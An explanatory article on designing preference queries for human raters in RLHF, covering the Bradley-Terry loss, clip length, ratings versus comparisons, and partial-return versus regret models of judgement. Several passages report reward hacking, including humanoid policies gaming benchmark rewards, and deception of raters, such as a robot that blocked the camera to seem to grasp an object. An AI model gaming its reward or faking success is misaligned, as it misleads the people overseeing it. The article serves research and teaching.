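# How to Design Preference Queries for Human Raters Who Train AI Agents, Including the Option to Answer "Equal"

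## How an agent learns from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems in which people judge samples of a system's behaviour, and their judgements replace a score that a programmer would otherwise have to write. In the most common version, a rater watches two short recordings of the agent (the program being trained) and says which is better. Each request for a comparison is called a preference query. Researchers have used RLHF on simulated robots, video games and image generators, and most visibly on the language models behind chatbots. The version that relies on comparisons and rankings still goes by an older name, preference-based reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classifies it as one branch of RLHF but notes that the literature uses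 the two names loosely.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, at each step an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, often with later rewards counting for less, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a small driving game in which three rewards define the whole task: the vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

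Few tasks outside games can be scored with three numbers. Success is often hard to define formally, let alone measure, as it is for a robot that helps around the house. Even when a designer can define it, for example with a signal given when the robot finishes, that signal may be so rare that the agent never encounters it. Designers then add smaller rewards for things that usually accompany success, such as moving towards the target object, but the agent may learn to collect those without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The cases that Kaufmann and colleagues list include agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

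In practice, people design reward functions by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) drew on correspondence with research teams about how they had arrived at theirs. All eight teams that described the process had adjusted a formula by hand until the car drove acceptably. Language models have since taken over some of this work, writing reward code and revising it based on how the trained policy behaves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, notes that their rewards typically far outperform human-written ones.

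But benchmark scores are also rewards that somebody wrote, and agents can hack them too. On two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the official reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. To rule out a fluke of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable reward. The raters were only two of the paper's authors, but most people would probably agree with them about the hopping. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

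Another way around the problem is to have the agent infer the reward from a demonstration. But someone has to give a good demonstration, which is difficult when the robot has six legs, and agents that learn this way struggle to outperform their teacher. According to *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), ranking two of the agent's attempts requires the least expertise, followed by correcting an attempt, demonstrating a solution, and assigning a reward to every state, which requires the most.

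### The training loop

The standard procedure runs as follows.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, which at the start may be close to random, and the system records what happens.
2. The system cuts clips from the recordings and sends them to a rater in pairs.
3. The rater answers, and the system stores the pair together with the answer.
4. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model, a learned function (nowadays usually a neural network) that takes a state and an action and returns a number. The aim is for the clips that raters preferred to get higher totals.
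5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can.
6. The agent now behaves differently, so the system draws new pairs from the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model is needed because an agent may require millions of steps of experience, more than any rater can score. A rater can answer some hundreds or thousands of queries, and the reward model generalizes from those answers to score everything else the agent does. The agent can keep training against the current reward model while the rater works through a backlog of queries, although the rewards it learns from will change as new answers come in.

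The method depends on step 6 because the reward model has evidence only about the kinds of behaviour that raters have seen. Training pushes the agent towards whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour that no rater has judged, where the score may be badly wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that when comparisons were gathered only at the outset, agents playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. Fresh queries let raters correct such errors, though an agent may still come to exploit the raters' own mistakes.

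### The Bradley-Terry formula and the loss

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write $R_A$ for the partial return of clip A, meaning the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps, and $R_B$ for that of clip B. The probability that the rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(R_A)}{\exp(R_A) + \exp(R_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R_B - R_A)}$$

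Only the difference between the sums matters. Equal sums give 0.5, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead. (Chess ratings use the same formula, with players in place of clips.)

The loss measures how badly the predictions match the answers. For each stored query, let $\mu_A$ be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 otherwise, and let $\mu_B$ be the reverse; a tie answer usually counts as half a choice for each. The cross-entropy loss adds up, over all the queries,

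$$-\left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

which is just the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that actually came.

Suppose the reward model gives the three steps of clip A rewards of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and those of clip B rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The sums are 3 and 2, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If the rater chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31. Fitting adjusts the rewards to reduce the loss, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the rater didn't choose, which is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B.

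If many raters compare the same pair and 73 in 100 choose A, the updates in the two directions cancel and the reward difference stays at 1. If 90 in 100 choose A, the difference settles at about 2.2. The size of a learned reward difference therefore reflects how consistently raters answered. A query format that makes raters more consistent increases the learned differences, even though nobody's opinion about the behaviour has changed. Increasing all the differences by the same factor would do little harm, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. But if only some kinds of pair become easier to judge, the differences grow unevenly, which can change what the agent learns to do.

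The formula also applies each answer equally to every step in the clip. When the rater chooses A, the steps that didn't influence the choice get the same training signal as those that did. The model can learn which steps mattered only from many overlapping comparisons, in which the important steps appear alongside different unimportant ones.

This method assumes that people compare clips by something like the sum of rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most work makes this assumption. Other researchers have proposed that raters respond instead to regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available from the same starting point. If the assumption is wrong, the fit will still produce a reward function, but it will be a poorer approximation of what the raters wanted.

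### The three parts of a preference query

A preference query consists of the items shown, the question asked and the answers allowed. Changing any of these can change the data, even if the rater's values stay the same.

Raters can judge only what the items show them. In the 2026 benchmark, people watched videos and rated whether the agent had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on a set of table-top manipulation tasks, where success is visible (for example, whether a button went down), but at 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* attributes the lower correlations to success depending on quantities that a video hides or obscures, such as contact force, or forward speed in a clumsy gait. A rater who compares two clips of an arm being scratched, with no force reading, may well prefer the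 clip in which the scratching hurts.

The question determines which of the rater's opinions is recorded. Two raters agreed fairly closely on whether the agent had done the task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had done it naturally (0.54). If the question is "Which is better?", each rater decides how much weight to give each consideration. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the wording of the question and shifted people's choices towards the pattern that a given preference model predicts, although the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. They endorse the view that human judgements in RLHF are better thought of as survey measurements than as readings of a stable preference. That seems right, since pollsters have long known that a survey's wording affects its results.

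The allowed answers determine what the data records when a rater has no clear preference. Under forced choice, a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess looks the same in the data as a considered judgement. A tie answer records that the two clips are close in value. A can't-tell answer records that this rater could not judge this pair, and a designer may want to discard such pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes, so a designer who offers a third answer must also decide how the fitting procedure should handle it.

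### From handwriting samples to robots

The mathematics for learning from comparisons dates from long before AI agents. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) makes use of the fact that an observer who sees the same pair twice may answer differently. It assumes that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value. The further apart two typical values are, the more consistently observers pick the same winner, so the distance can be calculated from the proportion of times each specimen wins. In the simplest case, where all impressions fluctuate equally and independently, a specimen that wins 73% of the time has a typical value about 0.87 standard deviations above its rival's, where the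 standard deviation is that of a single impression.

Thurstone's "first requirement" was to specify what the observer is to judge, which is the purpose of the question in a preference query. He stated his law for experiments that allow no "equal" judgements. It assumes that any difference the observer perceives, however slight, decides the answer, though Thurstone conceded that this was probably not quite true of very small differences.

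The Bradley-Terry model serves the same purpose but uses a logistic curve, which differs slightly from the normal curve. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 without knowing that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had described it in 1928, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts.

Two groups independently proposed using comparisons in reinforcement learning in 2011. One worked on swarm robotics, where the goal belongs to the whole swarm, so nobody knows what reward to give a single robot, and a person can hardly demonstrate what that robot should do. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), the robot performs a complete run and an expert ranks it against earlier runs. The robot then learns to estimate the expert's ranking and trains on that estimate before performing again. In a simulated maze, the robot reached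 its target after showing the expert 39 runs on average, compared with 140 when every candidate policy went straight to the expert. The expert was a program that preferred whichever run came closer to the target or reached it sooner. It declared a tie when the difference was under 50 distance units or 50 time steps, so this early experiment already included an indifference threshold. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had the system choose which run to show next, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems.

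Those queries used whole runs, which take time to watch. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) instead used pairs of short runs from the same starting state, only 10 steps long in most of its tests. The rater, again a program, had to choose the run that looked more like the target behaviour and could not answer "equal". To allow for mistakes, the paper modelled the rater's errors with a normal curve, much as Thurstone had, so that errors were more likely when the runs were harder to tell apart.

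By 2014, Akrour and colleagues had observed that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely, while short ones work only if someone already knows which starting states are worth looking at. They kept the long demonstrations and modelled the errors. In their model, the rater never errs when the difference in value exceeds some limit. Below that limit, the error rate rises steadily as the difference shrinks, reaching 50% when the two demonstrations are equal in value. A rater's error rate therefore depends partly on which queries the system presents. The researchers were surprised to find that their simulated rater made more mistakes when the system assumed the rater was less competent than it really was. Under that assumption the system learned more slowly, so it kept presenting poor demonstrations that were hard to compare.

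## The pair of clips shown to the rater

Akrour and colleagues used long demonstrations and modelled the resulting errors. Three years later Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, cut the agent's behaviour into clips of 1 to 2 seconds. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier experiments had, but used less than ten times as much of people's time. Later studies have reused their tasks, clip length and instruction wording.

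### The 2017 experiments

The team tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and on seven Atari video games. The researchers withheld each task's existing reward function or score from the agent and used it only to measure how well the agent had learned. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. Most of the raters were contractors who had read a short description of the task. They watched two clips, then chose one, rated them equal or answered that they couldn't tell. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so an experiment needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. By the researchers' estimate, 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 spent on computing.

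The researchers also trained agents with a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. This is a useful baseline for query design because the simulated rater uses the reward directly, without having to interpret a video. If the agent learns less from human answers, either some information was lost between the video and the answer, or the person wanted something other than the official reward.

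On the robot tasks, 700 answers trained agents nearly as well as the true reward did. Depending on the task, people needed anywhere from the same number of answers as a simulated rater to about twice as many to teach the same thing. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, people clearly outperformed the simulated rater. The researchers had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this apparently guided learning better than the small bonus for standing in the true reward.

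The agent for each Atari game was trained on 5,500 human answers. On most games, it did about as well as an agent trained on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse, and often about as well as one trained on 3,300 simulated answers. The paper suggests that contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, or worked in bursts that concentrated the answers on a narrow range of situations. In the racing game Enduro, the true score goes up only when the agent passes a car, which an untrained agent rarely does. Human raters gave credit for getting closer to passing, and the agent trained on their answers did better than one trained on the true score with a comparable algorithm.

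These ratios are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while each simulated result is an average of three or five runs. For two of the eight robotics tasks, the rater was one of the paper's authors.

The team's real goal was to teach behaviour that has no reward function. Acting as raters themselves, they taught the hopping robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 answers. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post announcing the work, adds that they spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a much less elegant flip.

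### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues chose clips of 1 to 2 seconds based on how long raters took to judge them. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation, whatever the length. With longer clips, judging time rose roughly in line with length, and they tried to pick the shortest clips for which this was true. They also found that longer clips helped significantly more per clip but significantly less per frame.

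A made-up example shows why that is a sensible place to stop. Suppose a rater needs 3 seconds for any pair of clips up to 1.5 seconds long, and proportionally more after that, so a pair of 3-second clips takes 6 seconds. Cutting the clips to half a second saves no time and gives the reward model less to learn from. With 3-second clips, the rater answers one query in the time that two queries about 1.5-second clips would take. Those two queries would cover the same amount of footage and teach the reward model more, because it learns more per frame from shorter clips. The team also tried single frames on the robotics tasks and concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

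Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, derive a similar trade-off mathematically. Their rater judges a clip by the rewards in it plus a guess about how well the agent will do afterwards, and the guess can be wrong by up to $\nu$. If clips are $L$ steps long and the rater watches $N$ steps in total, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the estimated value of the policy is no more than

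$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The first term grows with clip length because the same viewing budget covers fewer clips. The second shrinks because the guess is about a more distant future. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, going from 5-step to 50-step clips cuts the weight on the guess from 0.96 to 0.61 but makes the first term about 3.2 times as large. A bigger viewing budget reduces only the first term, so the best clip length increases. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best length rose steadily as the budget grew from a sixteenth of the standard amount to twice the standard.

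Those tests used a simulated rater that answered each query 50 times, far more than a designer would ask of a person. The budget also counts only the steps watched, not the time a person spends working out what is happening. That time is fixed however short the clip is, which makes very short clips inefficient, so the formula probably favours clips that are somewhat too short for people.

Length affects the reward model as well, because each answer applies equally to every step in the clip. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used simulated preferences between complete runs, and suggests that its results may have been noisy because it was hard to tell which moments had earned the preference. But shorter clips aren't always better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested clips of 1 to 20 steps with simulated raters,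 and longer clips improved learning substantially in some conditions and not at all in others.

Clips for human raters also have a minimum useful length. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, found 50-step clips of the hopping robot too short to judge and allowed up to 200 steps. They set that limit because much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder. A step count copied from another paper may be far too short, because the time per step varies. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which used other tasks, 50 steps lasted about 2 seconds, while the 1.5-second robot clips of 2017 ranged from 15 to 60 steps. The clip needs to last long enough for the rater to see a whole event, such as a complete hop.

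### Comparisons and absolute scores

A designer could also show one clip at a time and ask for a score. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially on the robotics tasks. They give no figures for this observation.

The researchers tested whether the reward model learns better from error-free comparisons or error-free scores. For the scores, a simulated rater supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though exact totals contain far more information than a choice between two clips. This was probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little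 more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

A later experiment with people favoured rating one clip at a time. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 20 people without expertise in the tasks. Each spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs, in random order, with clips again 1 to 2 seconds long. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparing more demanding. Agents learned about as well from the ratings as from the comparisons, or better. The gap in speed was widest for a running robot whose clips often looked very similar, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating.

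Part of that gap arises because each comparison involves two clips. At 8.7 comparisons a minute, participants watched 17.4 clips a minute, which was faster than in the other format, but they gave fewer answers. In both formats, an answer was a choice between two options.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. It is much easier to call clips good or bad consistently than to give them numbers consistently. When one of the paper's authors rated clips on scales of different sizes, scales with three to seven classes worked better than those with two or eight. White and colleagues attribute the drop at eight to the difficulty of rating consistently on so fine a scale.

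Scales also differ between people. Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants choose their own scales, which ended up with between 4 and 12 classes. Participants could add a class below the lowest if they saw a worse clip. They reported a light workload (2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7), but nobody in the study made comparisons, so we can't tell which method is less work. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant and warn against comparing raw ratings across people. Comparisons have an advantage here because they don't depend on each rater's scale. If one rater gives two clips 3 and 5 and another gives them 7 and 9, a comparison records only that both prefer the second clip.

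A comparison doesn't record whether either clip was any good. A rater who sees two terrible clips can pick the less terrible one or answer "equal", but either answer gives the reward model no information about how far both are from success. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, which quickly give a rough overall picture, and switching to comparisons for finer distinctions. That seems sensible, since ratings stop being informative once most clips fall into the same class.

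### What the rater cannot see

Wilson and colleagues showed pairs of runs that began in the same state. This requires a simulator that can be reset to any chosen state. The 2017 team did not rely on one, so their clips generally began in different states. Suppose a hopping robot is already hopping steadily in clip A and continues, while in clip B it starts on the ground and stands up. Clip A has the higher partial return, but a rater impressed by the recovery may still choose B. The reward model will then raise its scores for the steps the robot spent on the ground. To address this, the team told the contractors rating Atari games to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

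Raters also take into account what would probably happen after a clip ends, which the Bradley-Terry formula leaves out. Assmus and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to reach a goal. People will prefer a clip in which it moves towards the goal to one in which it moves away, even if the average distance is the same in both. If the reward depends only on distance, the two partial returns are equal, so the formula predicts an even split.

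Short clips can also lack the context a rater needs to judge them. In Qbert, a game about hopping between blocks to change their colour, the agent trained by a simulated rater eventually came near the level of one trained on the true score, but the agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues think short Qbert clips may be confusing. The simulated rater's better result supports this explanation. So does the fact that the human raters had to play each game for five minutes beforehand, so they should have known the rules. However, this evidence comes from only one run. The team also found that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they provided more context.

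Other quantities never appear in a video. The standard rewards for the robotics tasks include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Raters can't see torque, so the researchers removed the penalty. This was reasonable for an experiment, because otherwise raters would have been marked down for ignoring something they couldn't see. On a real robot, though, large torques wear out the motors, so a designer who cares about torque must either display it to raters or add the penalty to the learned reward by hand.

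In the Atari games, the researchers blacked out the score, along with the count of enemy ships in one game and the speedometer in another, because the reward model could otherwise have learned to read the score off the screen. Raters presumably saw the black areas too, since the paper describes a change to the game's display. A designer could restore the numbers for the rater alone, but the rater's answers might then depend on information missing from the reward model's input. The model can't learn the reason for such answers, so they look like noise.

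Information hidden from raters is most harmful when the agent is trained on their answers. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Raters approved, and training reinforced the behavior. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

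*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the two clips on that basis. The paper proves that under certain conditions the resulting policy will make its performance look better than it is, go out of its way to make a good impression, or both. A designer who knows exactly what the rater can and can't see can sometimes still work out the true reward from the answers. In other realistic cases that isn't possible, even with more answers of the same kind.

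The obvious remedy is to show raters more information alongside the clips. *FARPLS* (2024), a labelling system for videos of robot arms, supplements the videos with information about features that raters might otherwise miss. The interface in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) displayed each clip's total reward above the animation, for five volunteers to consult when a pair was hard to judge, though in practice this number would not be available. The paper argues that the volunteers didn't simply follow the reward, and describes a type of pair in which most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This suggests that they used their own judgement when they had a clear preference. In close cases, however, they could rely on the displayed reward, and an answer copied from it carries no information about what the person wanted. Displaying a physical measurement,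 such as contact force, would inform the rater without suggesting an answer.

### Pairs and larger groups

Raters still usually see two videos side by side. In *PAWS* (2026), for example, ten people each compared 50 such pairs for each of two robot tasks. Participants in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* watched the clips one after the other, which lets a rater give each clip full attention but requires them to remember the first while watching the second.

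Some researchers have raters compare groups of clips instead of pairs, so that one answer covers many clips. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) reports that comparing groups of runs was 17.8% more effective than comparing pairs in its human evaluation. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more elaborate version and tests it against the standard display.

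Half of the interface shows a circular chart of all the clips from the current round, with similar behaviours grouped into clusters and sub-clusters. The rater selects two clusters, or accepts the system's suggestion, and the other half of the screen plays the two groups of videos. Before choosing the better group, the rater can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group. The system then converts the answer into ordinary pairs for training. Groups of five and eight clips could yield 40 pairs, but the system draws only eight, enough for every clip to appear at least once. When the researchers used all possible pairs, the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

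After half an hour of training, ten people who worked with reinforcement learning tried both displays on the hopping robot. They gave feedback with each display for 21 minutes, in seven three-minute rounds, and the system retrained the agent between rounds. The researchers varied which display came first. The final agents earned an average true reward of 1043 with groups and 648 with pairs. Groups produced the better agent in seven of the ten cases, and the four best agents overall. But results varied widely between participants, and with only ten of them, the researchers do not claim statistical significance.

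Participants produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs in the same time, and 10.8% of those preferences contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The first figure counts the pairs that the system generated, not the rater's separate judgements. Eight pairs can come from one group answer, so if the rater chooses the wrong group, most of the eight are likely to be wrong.

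Participants rated the group display as more efficient and more useful, and the pairwise display as easier to use. Nearly all felt they had more control with groups. One participant who did very well with both displays said groups allowed more comparisons and a better choice of videos, but pairs were quicker to judge and "less cognitively demanding". The participants were specialists, though, and contractors paid to answer thousands of queries might well find that the chart isn't worth the effort.

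The same paper includes a simulation that helps explain the benefit. Over six tasks, simulated raters who compared groups of their own choosing trained agents that scored 69% higher, on a normalized scale, than those trained from pairs. When the researchers allowed every method the same number of preferences, groups picked by the system did worse than pairs. Groups picked by the rater still did better than pairs, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Much of the gain therefore came from the number of preferences, and the rest, if it is real, from the rater's freedom to choose what to compare. The simulated rater also made that choice using the true average reward of each group, whereas a person has to find good comparisons by looking through the chart. Partly for this reason, Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round. They also doubt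 that the design would scale to output as varied as a language model's.

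## The question the rater is asked

Two people who want the same thing from an agent can answer "Which is better?" in opposite ways. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows a car that scrapes the wall and escapes. Someone who judges only what happened will choose the first clip, since nothing bad has happened in it, while someone who judges the driving will choose the second. Bradley Knox and colleagues use this example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and suspect that most readers would choose the second.

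### Instructions and tie-breakers

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors written instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to "only decide on events you actually witness". In the case of the two cars, a contractor following these instructions would pick the clip of the car heading for the wall.

The team then spelled out what counted as better for each task. For the one-legged hopping robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and moving left was worse than staying still. If the two robots were roughly tied on that, the one with the higher centre won. For the four-legged Ant, standing upright came first, and speed to the right broke ties.

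Suppose the hopping robot covers about the same ground in two clips but stands taller in clip A. A rater who had only the first criterion would answer "equal", and the fitting procedure would move the two predicted reward sums closer together. With the tie-breaker, the rater picks A, and the fitting procedure raises the predicted reward for standing tall. The reward model learns more from the pair this way, but it learns about the designer's second priority.

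Under the ranked list, no amount of height makes up for a clear difference in distance, but in a reward function that adds the two, enough height can. How much weight the reward model gives to height depends on the mix of pairs it receives. Pairs that tie on distance raise that weight, and pairs in which the robot that went further was also lower reduce it. Early in training, when the robot hardly moves, ties on distance are probably common, so the model may learn to reward height before distance. The team didn't compare training with and without the tie-breakers, so it's unclear how much this matters.

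Another of their rules breaks ties without a second criterion. In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to keep a green dot close to a red one. The team told raters that staying at an intermediate distance throughout was better than being near for a while and far for a while. This rule also specifies the shape of the reward function. If the reward is minus the distance, a clip with distances of 0 and 2 ties with a clip with distances of 1 and 1, because both total −2. If the reward is minus the squared distance, the clips total −4 and −2, and the steady clip wins, as the rule requires.

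In the pendulum task, the pendulum could drift off the screen, so the team told raters to prefer a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen to one that was out of sight. This rule let raters choose in some cases where they would otherwise have answered "can't tell". The team still warned them to expect many ties in which both pendulums had fallen.

Changing the rater's criterion changes what the agent learns, even in the same game. In the racing game Enduro, the usual instruction was to pass as many cars as possible, but in a second version the rater favoured staying level with the other cars. After about 1,300 queries, which the researchers answered themselves, the agent stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for much of the run, although changes of background confused it.

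### Partial return and regret

Researchers have formalized the two ways of judging the cars. Let a clip pass through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_L$, with an action $a_t$ and a reward $r_t$ at each step. Its partial return is $r_0 + \dots + r_{L-1}$. Regret requires two more quantities: $V^*(s)$, the highest return the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$, the highest it can expect if it takes action $a$ there first. The regret of the clip is

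$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Each term is zero if the action was one of the best available, and positive otherwise, so a flawless clip has a regret of zero. When actions have no random effects, the sum reduces to

$$V^*(s_0) - \left[(r_0 + \dots + r_{L-1}) + V^*(s_L)\right]$$

This is the best total available at the start minus the best total still possible at the end, counting what the agent has already collected. The regret model of preferences keeps the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each partial return with minus the regret:

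$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\text{regret}_A - \text{regret}_B)}$$

Suppose a van on a grid loses 1 point per move until it reaches its goal, which ends the run. Two clips start 5 moves from the goal and last 2 moves. In clip A the van drives towards the goal and ends 3 moves away. In clip B it drives away from the goal and ends 7 moves away. Both partial returns are −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The best total from the start is −5. After clip A the van can still finish with $-2-3=-5$, so the clip's regret is 0. After clip B it can finish with $-2-7=-9$ at best, so the regret is 4. The regret model gives clip A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 0.98, of being preferred.

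An answer of "equal" therefore means different things depending on what the rater compares. A rater who compares partial returns should call these two clips equal, while one who compares regret should call two flawless clips equal even if one reaches a big reward and the other shows a van making good progress on an empty road.

The accounts agree in the special case where two complete runs share a starting state and actions have no random effects. Nothing remains to be gained at the end of either run, so the difference in regret equals the difference in partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares complete runs partly for this reason.

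### Which account fits people's answers

Knox and colleagues tested the accounts on people in 2022, using a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught them the scoring rules and had them drive the van. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded can't-tell answers and all answers from participants who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it. That left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

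The regret model predicted these answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses mean that the regret model gave the actual answer a probability of about 57% on (geometric) average, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for the coin. Regret fitted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that did more for the van's prospects, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

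The choice of model also affected the learned reward. When the researchers split the answers into sets of roughly 18 to 90, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the other model. With about 180 answers or more, rewards from both models always did.

These participants could see the whole map and knew the scoring, so they were well placed to guess what the van could still achieve. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* acknowledges that the regret account assumes people recognize the best behaviour, which is less likely when they lack expertise.

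They may also misjudge what the agent can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, and their beliefs about its abilities significantly affected their preferences. For example, a rater who thinks the car could have braked in time will see a swerve as a mistake, while one who thinks it couldn't may approve. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that, with language models, a preference for an unfinished piece of behaviour can reverse if people imagine a worse future for it.

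Answers based on partial return can also leave out information the agent needs. Suppose the van gained 1 point per move instead of losing 1. For clips of equal length, every difference in partial return would stay the same, so the same answers would fit equally well. But the best policy would now be to drive around forever without reaching the goal. Only pairs in which one clip ends early can rule out this reward. Knox and colleagues had to collect a second batch of answers about such pairs, because without those answers the partial-return model produced a policy worse than random driving.

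Chance causes a similar problem. Take a bet that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability. Someone who compares outcomes without error will always rank winning above not playing, and not playing above losing. They would give the same answers if the prize were 9, even though the bet would then lose points on average. Someone who compares decisions would prefer betting when the prize is 11, whether or not the bet won, and not playing when it is 9. The paper proves that unlimited answers based on regret are always enough to recover the best policies, while answers based on partial return sometimes aren't.

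### Changing how raters answer

If people naturally judge by something other than partial return, a designer can change the formula or try to influence how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach in five experiments with the same delivery game. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched those of someone following the target account without error, first for a control group and then for the group the researchers tried to influence.

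| What the researchers changed | Target account | People (influenced / control) | Matching answers (control → influenced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained raters | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% |
| Trained raters | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained raters, then switched game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% |
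| Trained raters, then switched game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Reworded the question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% |
| Reworded the question, random outcomes | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% |

In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's score or its "opportunity cost" (the regret) next to the picture. Everyone answered the same question ("Which shows better behavior?"), and the researchers didn't tell them to use the numbers. The large effect shows that people readily adopt whatever measure is on the screen. But a designer wouldn't have these numbers in practice.

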